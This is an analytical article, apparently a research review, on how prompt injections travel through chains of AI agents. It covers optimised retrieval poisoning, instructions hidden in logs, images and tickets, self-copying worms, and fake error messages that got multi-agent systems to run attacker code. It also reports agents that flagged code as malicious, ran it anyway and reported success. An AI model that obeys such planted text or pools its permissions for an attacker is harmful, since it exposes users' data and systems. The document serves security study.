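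They then put a short string of tokens in front of the instruction. If *q* is the question, *d* the instruction, *x* the added string and *E* the function that turns text into a vector, the attacker wants the *x* that maximises

*f*(*x*) = sim(*E*(*q*), *E*(*x* followed by *d*))

where *sim* is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The attacker can't see the competing documents but can calculate *f* for any trial string, because companies such as OpenAI sell access to the function *E*. By testing batches of strings and building on the best ones, Chang and colleagues got the planted text retrieved almost every time, for as little as $0.21 per question.

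The attacker has to predict the question, since each string is made for a specific question. Coding agents' questions are probably easier to predict than most users', because thousands of programmers run into the same error message. However, the experiment ranked documents only by similarity, while a public search engine also uses other factors, such as how many sites link to a page.

The claimed jailbreak of Qwen 2.5-Max avoided this problem. Pliny the Liberator's prompt was 11 words long, and threat researcher Vitaly Simonovich told The Stack that a key phrase in it led Qwen's search tool to Pliny's own code repository. So Pliny both planted the text and chose the words that retrieved it, which an attacker targeting somebody else's coding agent can't do. Simonovich worried more about a malicious software package seeded in the same way. In the coding example, Gemini would only have to recommend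 the package, without any hidden instruction.

### What the connected model does with the page

Once Gemini has the page in its context, it may ignore the instruction, repeat it, warn about it or follow it. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 of the instructions they had found and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, with each page in four formats. Commercial models whose weights are not public followed the instructions in 5 of 800 runs (0.6%), and small open models did so in 4.2% of runs.

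Many of the instructions were invisible to human visitors, so the format of the page affected how often the models obeyed. The models obeyed in 1.1% of runs when they saw the page's HTML, and in 3.9% when the researchers reduced the page to plain text, which removed the signs that an instruction had been hidden. The small models obeyed 8% of the time on plain text. A determined attacker should do better, because the test used instructions already on the web, most of them crude and none refined against the models tested.

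An attacker trying to reach the offline agent would want to know how often the connected model's summary repeated the instruction, rather than how often that model obeyed it. Khodayari and colleagues recorded only whether each model obeyed or raised an alarm. The commercial models pointed out the instruction in a quarter of their runs, but if a warning quotes the instruction, the next model still receives it with the warning attached. In six runs, a model identified the instruction as malicious and followed it anyway.

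### Hostile text that reached Gemini

Security companies have got hostile text into Gemini through sources most users would not consider risky. Tenable's *The Trifecta* (September 2025) described three vulnerabilities, two that let an attacker's text in and one that let private data out.

The first vulnerability was in Gemini Cloud Assist, which helps engineers understand the logs of their company's cloud services. Every request to a web server includes a field that identifies the visitor's browser. The visitor's software fills in that field, the server copies it into a log, and anyone can send a request without an account. Tenable put an instruction in the field on a test system. When the mock victim asked Gemini to explain the log entry, the explanation included a phishing link. The second involved a malicious website that added entries to a visitor's search history, which Gemini later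 read to personalise its answers. The third was in Gemini's browsing tool. An instruction that had already reached Gemini could make it request a page from the attacker's server and include the user's saved information in the page's address.

According to Tenable, Google has fixed all three. It stopped showing clickable links in log summaries, rolled back the vulnerable personalisation model, and blocked this way of sending data out through the browsing tool. Removing clickable links protects a person who might click one, but it would do less for an AI agent reading the same summary, because the agent would still receive whatever text Gemini repeated. Google Cloud now lets other companies' coding tools call Cloud Assist, the same Gemini agent. In principle, an attacker could reach one of those tools by sending a request to the company's website, though Tenable's demonstration ended with a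 human reading the summary.

*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, published by the security firm Trail of Bits in August 2025, shows how to hide instructions in images. AI products often shrink a large image before passing it to the model. Trail of Bits made images in which readable text appears only after shrinking, so a user who inspects the original sees nothing wrong. The firm tested one on Gemini's command-line tool, which it had connected to Zapier, a service that automates tasks across applications. When the user uploaded the image, Gemini sent the user's calendar data to an attacker's email address. The Zapier connection was set to approve every tool call automatically, so the user had no chance to refuse. Similar images also worked on Gemini's web interface and on Google Assistant on an Android phone.

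The post recommends defences but mentions no fix from Google. The evidence for the result is Trail of Bits' own demonstration, although the firm released its image-making software, which lets others check the method. There is less evidence for the Qwen case. The Stack reports that others claimed to have repeated the trick on different models, but it cites no confirmation or fix from Alibaba.

Attacks of this kind have gained stages as AI products have gained tools and memory. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) arranges known incidents by date and finds that they grew from two stages to as many as five. At the time, only one attack on a coding assistant, AgentFlayer, had reached five stages, one of which was its spread to other systems through a software pipeline.

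### What survives the rewriting

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) provides early evidence that an instruction can survive one model's rewriting and still work on the next. Lee and Tiwari simulated applications in which one agent read an email, a PDF or a web page, and its output passed through a series of other agents, such as a summariser and an editor. They put the malicious text directly into the retrieved document, which skipped the search step.

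One version of the attack got the first agent to write out a command, which was then included in the second agent's input. Another version added a request for every agent to copy the whole instruction into its own output. When agents saw only part of the earlier messages, the simple command rarely got past the second agent, while the self-copying version could reach later ones. The self-copying version's success rate was about 20% lower in this setup than when all the agents shared a complete message history. But for data theft with a shared history and more than three agents, the simple command did slightly better, probably because the agents' job was already complicated without the copying.

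An attack on the coding agent has to get through only one handover, from Gemini to the agent, so the simple version could be enough. A more capable model may be harder to get to pass on the instruction, but more accurate when it does. When self-copying attacks failed on GPT-4o, the model had ignored the instruction in 66% of cases, compared with 9% for GPT-3.5, which more often did nothing or made a mistake. Lee and Tiwari tested only those two models in full.

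*Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents* (Fujinuma, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) provides a better measurement of a single handover. Its coding agents used "skills", documents explaining how to do a type of task, and some of these contained planted instructions. In one arrangement, the agent couldn't open the documents itself and had to ask a second model, which read them and passed on a cleaned-up version. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both roles, the agent attempted the planted action in 12.9% of 139 test cases, compared with 36.0% when it read the documents directly. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, the rate fell from 52.5% to 2.9%.

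The second model in this experiment had instructions to remove suspicious material, so an ordinary search assistant might let more of it through. Attacks succeeded in 11.5% of sessions where the agent and the second model had one exchange, but in 3% of those with three or more. The riskiest request was for the complete documentation, which made the second model more likely to pass on large blocks of text. A coding agent often has good reason to request this, because a command usually has to be exact to run.

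Rewording the attacks also helped them get through. Fujinuma and colleagues picked 43 cases in which the agent was especially vulnerable and tried each planted instruction in several forms, including Spanish and Japanese translations. At least one form worked in 81.4% of the cases without the second model and in 18.6% with it.

Each handover is another chance for the instruction to be lost. In *AgentWorm* (2026), an instruction spread from agent to agent for up to five hops. When it travelled as a fixed file or web address, chains averaged more than four hops. When a model had to write it out again at each hop, 74% of hops succeeded and chains averaged three hops.

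*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes a way to avoid this loss. The researchers simulated groups of people who each had a private assistant and exchanged ordinary documents. An instruction in one document entered an assistant's memory, and the assistant later wrote it into another document. Assistants that had to reproduce the instruction from memory left parts out, so the main version of the attack had each assistant send its new documents to the attacker's server, which inserted a clean copy of the instruction. In the larger simulations, this version reached 60–80% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna, through chains of up to eight hops. An offline agent could not contact the server, but it could receive a document that a connected model earlier in the chain had sent there for restoration.

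Planted text can also influence the offline agent when none of its wording survives. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026) arranged GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in chains of three and asked them whether Taiwanese voters should recall 32 officials. Every model had the same background evidence, but only the first also saw ten real social media comments, most in favour of recall. Each model passed its verdict and reasons to the next.

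On a scale from −1 (strongly against recall) to +1 (strongly in favour), the comments moved the first model by 0.171 on average. The third model, which never saw them, moved by 0.078. Most of the influence travelled in the written reasons, since the average shift in the later models almost disappeared when the models passed on only their numerical verdicts and confidence. Yet only 4.9% of the first model's explanations repeated a claim from the comments. This experiment concerns opinions, and an attacker who needs a particular line of code changed can't rely on a general change of attitude. But such a change could be enough to make a coding agent choose one software package over another, and a filter looking for the attacker's words in Gemini's answer would find nothing.

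### How one agent's report redirects another

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, showed how an attacker can take over a coordinating agent through content read by one of the agents it coordinates. They tested AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, three published frameworks for building multi-agent systems. In most of the setups, a coordinating agent divides the user's task among specialists, such as a web reader, a file reader, a programmer and an agent that runs code, and uses their reports to decide what to do next.

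Those reports mix the content a specialist has found with information about how the work is going, including error messages, and the attack exploits this mixture. The user asks the system to look at a file or web page, and the specialist reads it. The attacker has written the content to look like an error message saying that the system can open the file only by running it as a program. The specialist reports what it read. The coordinator mistakes the message for a real error and tells another agent to run the file, which contains the attacker's code.

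The specialist only passes the instruction along, but the coordinator relies on its reports. Triedman and colleagues call the specialist a confused deputy, because text from a stranger receives the trust that the system gives the specialist.

In the main web test, the system visited a malicious page that led it to download and run a program giving the attacker control of the computer. The table shows how often the program ran, out of 60 attempts for each combination.

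| Framework and method of coordination | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, coordinator with a written task list | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, coordinator without a task list | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, agents take turns in a fixed order | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| Crew AI | 62% | 43% | not tested | not tested |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

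The paper gives average success rates of 45% to 64% across the five setups, but the plain means of the AutoGen rows above are higher, at 67% to 77%. Three older prompt-injection templates succeeded at most 1% of the time in the setups where the researchers tried them. GPT-4o never ran the malicious code when the user directly asked it to, but it did so in 58% to 90% of attempts in these tests.

An agent's refusal or warning did not always stop the attack. In several Crew AI runs, the programming agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote warnings next to it. It still reported success to the coordinator, which had the code run. In one AutoGen run, the programming agent refused to write malicious code, but the file reader wrote some and warned in a comment not to run it, and another agent then ran it.

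In the coding example, Gemini acts as the web reader and the offline agent as the coordinator. The agent never sees the original page, and it may read a false error in Gemini's answer as an ordinary obstacle. Two differences make the attack harder than in Triedman and colleagues' tests. The systems they tested could download the program, while the offline agent has only what is in Gemini's answer or already in its folder. When one web page contained both the false error and the program, the attack's average success rates against AutoGen were only 19% to 22%. The program also opened a connection to the attacker's computer, which the agent's network restrictions would block, but an attacker who wanted to weaken the company's code wouldn't need that connection.

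All four models date from 2024. Newer models are much better at ignoring planted instructions, as GPT-5.6 was in OpenAI's tests, but false error messages are harder to guard against because a useful agent has to respond to real ones.

The agent may also receive the message too late. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), GPT-4o-mini followed a planted instruction 60% of the time when the instruction was in the first tool result, and never when it was in the fourth or fifth. The experiment limited the agent to five turns, so a late instruction left it little or no time to act. A coding agent that works for hours would have more opportunities to act on a late instruction.

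An agent that accepts the instruction still needs a tool that can carry it out. The agent in the example can edit the project's files, so it can switch off the security check. If it could only read files and suggest changes, a programmer would have to approve the change first.

### Multiplying the steps

The chance that the whole attack works is the product of the chances at each step, where each is the chance of success given that the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose that Gemini has retrieved the planted page, which counts as one exposure. If Gemini passes on 30% of planted instructions and the agent obeys 20% of the ones it receives, a single exposure succeeds 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, or 6% of the time. (These figures are invented.) If 50 exposures are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

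1 − (1 − 0.06)^50 ≈ 0.95

or about 95%. Retrieval can change the answer completely. If the page turned up in only one of every hundred searches, 50 searches would give the attacker about a 3% chance.

Independence is a strong assumption, because it means that a failure on the first exposure doesn't change the probability that the second will succeed. The exposures may share the same planted text, Gemini version, agent and settings, so whatever stopped the first attempt may stop the other 49. The next table keeps the 6% average but changes what stays fixed across the exposures.

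| What stays the same in all 50 exposures | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 95% |
| Whether Gemini passes the instruction on | 30% |
| Whether the agent obeys it | 20% |
| Both | 6% |

In the second row, for example, there is a 30% chance that Gemini always passes on this text. If it does, the agent has 50 independent chances to obey and will almost certainly do so at least once. Otherwise, no number of attempts will help.

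More generally, let *p* be the success rate for a particular combination of text, models and settings. The chance of at least one success in *n* exposures to the same combination is 1 − E[(1 − *p*)^*n*], where E is the average over combinations. Because (1 − *p*)^*n* is a convex function of *p*, variation in *p* can lower this chance but not raise it, for a given average *p*. Triedman and colleagues' results suggest that the variation is large, since the same attack on MetaGPT worked 90% of the time with GPT-4o and 2% with Gemini 1.5 Flash.

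The expected number of successes is three out of 50 in every row of the table, but correlation makes them more likely to occur together. If 50 companies run the same agent with the same Gemini tool, a planted text may fail at all of them or work at all of them. An attacker can make the attempts less alike by varying the text, which attacking models do automatically.

Multiplying percentages from separate experiments would also be a mistake. The 20% in the example has to describe instructions that Gemini has already rewritten, which may be more or less persuasive than the originals. Changes that help at one step can hurt at another. For example, a long, explicit instruction might be more likely to influence the agent but also easier for Gemini to detect.

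Chang and colleagues avoided this problem by running the whole chain, including retrieval. They added one malicious email to a collection of genuine ones and had the user ask for a summary of a common topic. In more than 80% of trials, the agents in a multi-agent system using GPT-4o retrieved the email, which led them to send out the user's SSH keys, which give access to other computers. The agents had a connection they could use to send the keys, and the attacker could add text to the collection just by sending an email.

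## Whether models obey other models more readily than people

An instruction that gets through Gemini reaches the offline agent as a message from another model, and the agent may not treat it as it would a request from a person. In July 2025, Lupinacci and colleagues reported that all 18 models they tested ran malware when another agent passed them the command, including some that had refused it from a user or a document. This suggests that models obey one another more readily than they obey people, although the detailed results support a narrower claim. In experiments on newer models, results vary with the model, its role and how the message reaches it.

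### The malware experiment

The researchers built three small applications around each model, and in each application they tried a different way to get a malicious program running on the agent's computer.

- In the direct test, a user typed the malicious prompt to an agent that could run commands in a terminal.
- In the document test, a user asked an ordinary question, and the agent retrieved a document that contained the prompt in tiny white text on a white background.
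- In the peer test, one agent (the reader) retrieved the document but had no terminal. It could send requests to another agent (the executor), which had a terminal but no contact with the user or the document.

Each prompt combined a command that would install and start the program with a message pressing the agent to run it. Pairing three commands with two messages gave six prompts, and each prompt got up to three runs per model. A run succeeded if the program connected to the attacker's machine.

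Seventeen of the 18 models (94.4%) ran the program at least once in the direct test, 15 (83.3%) in the document test, and all 18 in the peer test. Llama 4 ran it only in the peer test, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B ran it in the direct and peer tests but not in the document test. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy, and they suggest that safety training has concentrated on conversations with humans.

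Another proposed explanation is that the models treated having a tool as permission to use it, regardless of who was asking. In the direct test, five models recognised the request as malicious and ran the command anyway.

### How often the command ran

Lupinacci and colleagues called a model vulnerable if any of its trials succeeded, and each model had up to 18 trials per route. If every trial has an independent 10% chance of success, a model earns that label with probability

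1 − (1 − 0.1)^18 ≈ 0.85

If each trial has a 20% chance of success, a model's probability of earning the label rises to 98%, and all 18 models would earn it in about 72% of such experiments. A reported rate of 100% can therefore occur even when the command usually fails. A single model, Llama 4, also accounts for the gap between 94.4% and 100%.

The paper's appendix is more informative, because it records whether the program ran for each of the 108 combinations of model and prompt. The program ran in 80 combinations (74%) in the direct test, 63 (58%) in the document test and 88 (81%) in the peer test. Each entry covers up to three trials, so the rates for single trials may be lower. The table shows the 11 models whose results differed between the direct and peer tests.

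| Model | Direct (of 6 prompts) | Document | Peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Qwen3 30B | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Devstral 24B | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 6 | 4 | 4 |

On six models, more prompts worked through a peer than directly. Fewer worked through a peer on five models, and the other seven tied. The first four models in the table account for all of the peer route's advantage, and they were also the four that refused direct requests most often. A model that already ran all six commands for a user could not run more for a peer.

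Which route worked better also depended on the wording of the prompt. One message used disguised spelling and demanded immediate action. It got the program to run in 33 of 54 combinations in the direct test and 49 in the peer test. The other message told the agent to ignore what it knew about a topic and to give no answer until it had run the command. It succeeded 47 times in the direct test and 39 times in the peer test. If models simply trusted peers more than people, the peer route should have done better with both messages.

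Some of the failures in the peer test may have been the reader's, though. The executor could act only if the reader was deceived by the document and passed on a working command, so the totals may understate how readily the executors obeyed.

In a smaller test of GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the researchers replaced the terminal with a tool meant only to check whether another computer was reachable. In the direct and document tests, all three models still passed the malicious command to the tool along with the other computer's address. In the peer test none did, because the executor took only the address from the message. When the researchers switched to a file-search tool that could also start programs, the peer attack worked on all three.

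These are results for models released by mid-2025, and there appears to be no published rerun of the test on models from 2026.

### Trust, role or missing context

Chance is not a plausible explanation for Llama 4. It refused in every direct and document trial, then ran the program with four of the six prompts in the peer test. Something about the peer arrangement changed its behaviour, but the arrangement differed from the direct test in at least three ways:

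- The request came from an AI agent instead of a person.
- The executor's standing instructions described it as an assistant that other agents call on to complete specific operations. Its only job was to carry out what they sent.
- The executor received the bare command, without the document or the message that had surrounded it. Disguised spelling and orders to ignore prior knowledge are warning signs, and the executor never saw them.

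The executor may therefore have trusted a fellow AI, obeyed its assigned role, or lacked the information that would have made it suspicious. Lupinacci and colleagues argue that trust between agents is the only relevant difference because every agent has the same internal structure, but the executor's role and the information it had also differed.

In a newer experiment, reported in *Delegated Misalignment*, Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave six models 49 harmful tasks, first directly and then through a pair of agents running on the same model. The principal agent received the task, could delegate it, and had instructions that pressured it to finish. The subordinate agent saw only what the principal wrote to it.

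| Model | Complied fully when working alone | Principal delegated the task with its harmful aim intact | Subordinate carried out its instruction in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31% | 65% | 78% |
| Qwen3-Max | 14% | 31% | 63% |
| GPT-5 | 22% | 2% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24% | 2% | 29% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24% | 16% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20% | 6% | 4% |

All percentages are shares of the 49 tasks. Ying and colleagues conclude that models comply more readily in a subordinate role, which they call "role-bias compliance". However, the last column counts instructions as the principal wrote them, and principals often removed the harmful part. GPT-5's principal passed on a harmful aim in only one task, so the judge model had classed as safe at least 17 of the 18 instructions that the subordinate fully executed. Ying and colleagues think the rewrites often did not remove all of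 the harm, but some of the subordinate's work may have been harmless.

DeepSeek's compliance still increased after allowing for this objection. Even if its subordinate fully executed all 12 cleaned-up instructions, the other 26 of its 38 full executions followed harmful ones. Those 26 make up 53% of the tasks, compared with 31% when the model worked alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6's compliance decreased. In a further test, where subordinates had simulated tools, Claude made no malicious tool calls, while DeepSeek made them on 65% of tasks and GPT-5 and Gemini on 35% each. A subordinate role therefore made some models more compliant, but not all.

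Ying and colleagues' design can't separate the effect of the role from the effect of the missing context, because the subordinate never saw the original task. Commercial coding tools also work this way. In Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, each sub-agent has its own isolated context and returns only its results to the main agent (*MS-Eval*, 2026).

In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) measured what can be lost in such a handover. They planted forgeries in a collection of fictional records and asked Claude Code questions about the collection. Each forgery had an earlier date than the record it claimed to correct and lacked a reference line that every genuine record had. When Claude Opus 5 read the files itself, it pointed out the forgery's missing origin in all 180 trials and accepted the false claim once. When the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 read the files and reported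 back, Opus accepted the claim 75 times.

Haiku's reports mentioned the missing origin in only 96 of the 180 trials. But Opus accepted the claim in 21 of those 96, so Haiku's omissions can't be the whole explanation. With a different kind of forgery, Haiku left out the warning even more often, and the omissions did not predict which trials went wrong. Wang and Mannby suggest that delegation also removes the opportunity to check, since Opus made about half as many rounds of tool calls when it delegated.

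In a separate simulation, five models had to rely on a report from an agent that an attacker had already tried to mislead. They gave the wrong answer about 96% of the time. When they could also see the original record, they were never wrong, even though the reports were just as misleading.

These experiments concern false facts, which a model may accept more easily than a dangerous command. The attack did not transfer to a code repository, where the main agent could check a claim with one search. This suggests the attack would also be limited against the offline coding agent when Gemini makes claims about the project's own files, which the agent can search in the same way. The agent cannot independently check claims about the outside world.

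### Whether models trust other AI systems

Models often show less trust in AI agents than in people when experiments vary only the identity of the other party. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, used the trust game from behavioural economics. A player starts with $10 and sends any amount, *N*, to another player, who receives 3*N* and may return some of it. Sending money measures trust because the sender loses it if the other player returns nothing.

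Most of the models sent more money when the researchers described the other player as a human than when they described it as an AI agent. Vicuna-33b, an open model from 2023, sent an average of $0.40 more to humans and $0.84 less to agents than it did when the researchers didn't say which the other player was. The models were playing characters with names, ages and jobs that GPT-4 had invented, so a preference for humans may partly reflect a prediction of how such a person would play.

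This doesn't contradict the malware experiment, because the two measure different things. In the trust game, a model risks its own money on a prediction about how the other player will behave, and no order or job requires it to send any. In the malware experiment, the executor had an order and a job, and it could comply without judging whether the reader was acting in good faith.

A test closer to measuring obedience also suggests that models are suspicious of AI agents. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) sent 24 models requests for help with gaining power or taking it from someone else. Each request had two versions, one from a human and one from a user who claimed to be an AI agent. The odds of a refusal were about twice as high for the agent as for the human, compared with 1.4 times as high on a control set of requests that models tend to refuse for other reasons. The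 extra reluctance about power was greater in more capable models.

The models in this test had no tools and had their reasoning switched off, and the requests involved no illegal or harmful methods. Martorell and colleagues acknowledge that models might treat an agent acting through tools differently. They also cite *The interlocutor effect*, by El Yagoubi and colleagues, which found that models leak more personal data to agents than to humans. Any bias may therefore depend on what the agent requests.

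Models also differ in how far they defer to a peer on questions of fact. In another of Wang and Mannby's simulations, a peer contradicted a model's correct answer without giving evidence. Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol never changed their answers, but Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its answer 38% of the time. Some models are too sceptical. *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a study of AI search systems, found that coordinating models trusted research less once they had delegated it, even when their instructions described the other agent as a specialist in factual questions. One rejected a publication date that a sub-agent had reported because it recalled a different one.

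### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Researchers could separate the three explanations by sending a fixed command straight to an executor, without a reader, and varying three things independently:

- *Sender* (*S*): the instructions describe the requester as a human (0) or an AI agent (1).
- *Role* (*R*): the executor is a general assistant (0) or a component whose only job is to carry out requests (1).
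- *Context* (*C*): the command arrives with the text that surrounded it in the poisoned document (0) or alone (1).

These make eight conditions. If *p* is the probability that the executor runs the command, a simple model of the results is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b*₁*S* + *b*₂*R* + *b*₃*C*

where *a* is a baseline for each AI model and the other coefficients measure the effects of sender, role and missing context. A positive *b*₁ would be evidence that models obey AI agents more readily than people. If *b*₁ were near zero and *b*₂ or *b*₃ were large, the peer test would mostly have measured the executor's job description or its lack of information. Extra terms for combinations would show, for example, whether the role matters only when the context is missing.

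The command should appear at the same position in the executor's context in every trial, since position could itself affect the result. The researchers would also need to test harmless commands, to tell a refusal from a general failure to use the tool.

The experiment would need about 490 independent trials in each of two groups to detect a difference as small as the one between the overall rates in the direct and peer tests (74% and 81%). That many trials would give researchers an 80% chance of finding the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

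### Where another agent ranks

The position of a message matters because developers train models to rank the sources of their instructions. Wallace and others proposed this ranking in 2024, and later work has trained it with reinforcement learning, according to *Position, Role or Label?* (2026). *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) writes one version as

system ≻ user ≻ history ≻ tool

where ≻ means "takes priority over" when instructions conflict, and *history* is the earlier conversation.

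This ranking has no separate level for peer agents, so a peer's message gets the rank of whatever position the surrounding software puts it in. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly argues that a few labels fixed during training are too limiting for agents that read text from many different sources.

The gap is a fourth possible explanation for the malware results. In the document test, the malicious command sits in retrieved text, which has the lowest rank. In the peer test, the reader turns the same command into a request. If the software delivers that request as a user message, the command moves from the lowest rank to just below the system's instructions, without any person approving the change. The executor wouldn't need any special trust in AI systems to obey, because it would be treating the reader as its user. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*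 (2026) notes that developers generally don't train models to question a user's authority. Slingshot, the attacking model in the tag-along experiment, also sent its commands as ordinary user chat.

Training on the ranking helps only partly. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes the boundary between system and user instructions as brittle in commercial models, which can give too much weight to the user's request. Tests of the lower ranks have been less realistic. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier benchmark covering tool output used prewritten tool calls and results, so the models never chose an action in a working environment.

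The ranking also governs only which instructions a model should follow, and a false statement isn't an instruction. Wang and Mannby delivered the same false report in two ways. Tool results have the least authority to give instructions, yet models accepted the report in 102 of 120 trials (85%) when it arrived as a sub-agent's tool result, compared with 18 of 39 (46%) when it arrived as a message from a peer.

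In the coding example, the agent's training not to obey tool output gives it some protection from an order hidden in Gemini's answer. That training doesn't cover a false claim that a particular package is the official fix for an error, and the agent might treat the claim as true and install the package.

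## How agents with little access get others to act for them

When one agent acts on another's request, it normally uses its own permissions, which the sender may not have. An attacker who can reach only an agent with little access, such as one that summarises incoming email, may therefore still do damage through an agent with more access, even if that agent is offline. This is the confused deputy problem, which programmers knew about long before language models existed.

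### The compiler that overwrote the bills

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file where it would save debugging information. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and stored them in a system directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to files there.

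The company's billing records were in the same directory. A customer who had no right to change the billing file directly learned its name and gave it to the compiler as the place to write debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considers several repairs and finds a problem with each. The compiler couldn't reject every file outside the customer's directory, because people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It couldn't reject every file in the system directory either, since someone with proper access might want output there. A list of sensitive files would need updating whenever staff added another. The code that wrote the debugging file was originally correct and became unsafe only when Tymshare gave the compiler an extra permission for a different purpose.

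The problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources and the operating system gave it no way to specify which one it was using. It was supposed to use the customer's authority for the debugging file and Tymshare's for the statistics. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, then found that some programs needed authority from more than two sources.

Hardy's solution is the *capability*, an unforgeable reference that identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it, and so could not give one to the compiler.

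### When the deputy is a language model

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the agent version of the problem. If *R* is the set of permitted pairings between a person or program and a resource, an agent is a confused deputy when it accesses a resource for which

(*user*, *resource*) ∉ *R* but (*agent*, *resource*) ∈ *R*

In the paper's example, an employee asks an agent for everyone's salary. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does, and it answers.

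That definition fits Hardy's customer. It doesn't fit an indirect prompt injection, where the user often has every permission the attack needs. Suppose a personnel manager asks the agent to summarise a CV, and a hidden instruction in the CV asks for the salaries. The manager and the agent may both read the database, so comparing their permissions reveals nothing wrong. The person without permission is the applicant. A definition that covered this case would also have to ask whether

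(*author*, *resource*) ∈ *R*

where *author* is whoever wrote the text that led to the action. Software can easily identify the user who is logged in, but it is much harder to identify which sentence in a model's context caused a tool call.

*Silent Egress* (2026) describes an agent as a deputy confused about what the user meant, whereas Hardy's compiler was confused about whom it was serving. A user who asks an agent to open a web page has asked it to read whatever is there, and the agent can't reliably tell whether following an instruction on the page is part of the task.

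The agent is also less predictable than the compiler, because its decisions depend on the wording of its prompt and partly on chance, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out. Tymshare's compiler would have overwritten the bills every time a customer supplied that file name, so programmers could reproduce the fault and check that a repair worked. But an agent might refuse a request in nine tests and carry it out in the tenth.

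### Adding up the permissions

Developers often give different agents different levels of access. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) describes an arrangement in which agents with few privileges fetch information, others review it, and agents with more privileges take the consequential actions. This keeps powerful tools away from the agents that read strangers' text, but the protection is weaker than it looks if those agents can ask the more privileged ones to act for them.

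*Authorization Architectures* describes one way this could go wrong. A user asks a coordinating agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, which requires only reading. One of the messages contains a request for a payment. The coordinator passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the job was read-only. The finance agent's tool has valid credentials, so the payment service makes the payment. The service can verify the caller's identity but has no way to detect that the request came from a stranger's email.

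The next table adds a third agent to that example.

| Agent | Can read | Can change | Can send outside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inbox agent | Email from anyone | Nothing | Nothing |
| Finance agent | Suppliers' bank details | Supplier records and payments | Nothing |
| Mail agent | Text that other agents give it | Nothing | Email to any address |

None of these agents alone could carry out a theft that starts with a stranger's email. The inbox agent receives the attacker's message but can't access the bank details. The finance agent has the details but no contact with strangers, and the mail agent can write to anyone but has nothing confidential to send.

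The inbox, finance and mail agents can carry out the attack together. The inbox agent passes the attacker's request to the finance agent, which never connects to the internet. The finance agent looks up the bank details, replaces one supplier's account number with the attacker's, and gives the list to the mail agent, which emails it out.

More generally, let *P*(*a*) be the permissions of agent *a*, and let *D*(*a*) be the set containing *a* and every agent to which it can pass work, directly or through others. An attacker who controls what *a* does can use at most the permissions in

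*E*(*a*) = ⋃ *P*(*b*), taken over every *b* in *D*(*a*)

For the inbox agent, *P* contains only the ability to read email, while *E* contains everything in the table. *E* is an upper limit, because each agent still has to accept the request and pass on what the next one needs. *E* can grow even if nobody changes the inbox agent. If the company adds an agent that can delete backups and lets the finance agent call it, an email from a stranger could in principle get the backups deleted. Tymshare's compiler became dangerous in a similar way, through a change that nobody connected with debugging files.

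### The ServiceNow ticket

ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use to run help desks and other internal services, and its Now Assist product adds AI agents to that software. In November 2025, the security company AppOmni published a test in which its researcher Aaron Costello got these agents to reveal a support ticket to a user who wasn't allowed to read it.

Costello set up several agents in a place where only an administrator could use them. Two of them came ready-made from ServiceNow. One read and summarised support tickets in order to categorise them, and the other could read, create and update records in a large group of tables. He also created an ordinary user who could file tickets but couldn't read other people's. The attack then went as follows:

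1. The ordinary user filed a ticket. In its description, Costello had written instructions for any agent that read it: copy the text of a particular protected ticket into this one before continuing, and find another agent to help if necessary.
2. The administrator had the categorising agent process the new ticket, and the agent read the description.
3. The categorising agent needed help to edit a record, so the platform brought in the record-management agent.
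4. That agent read the protected ticket and copied its text into the ordinary user's ticket.
5. The ordinary user opened their own ticket and read the text.

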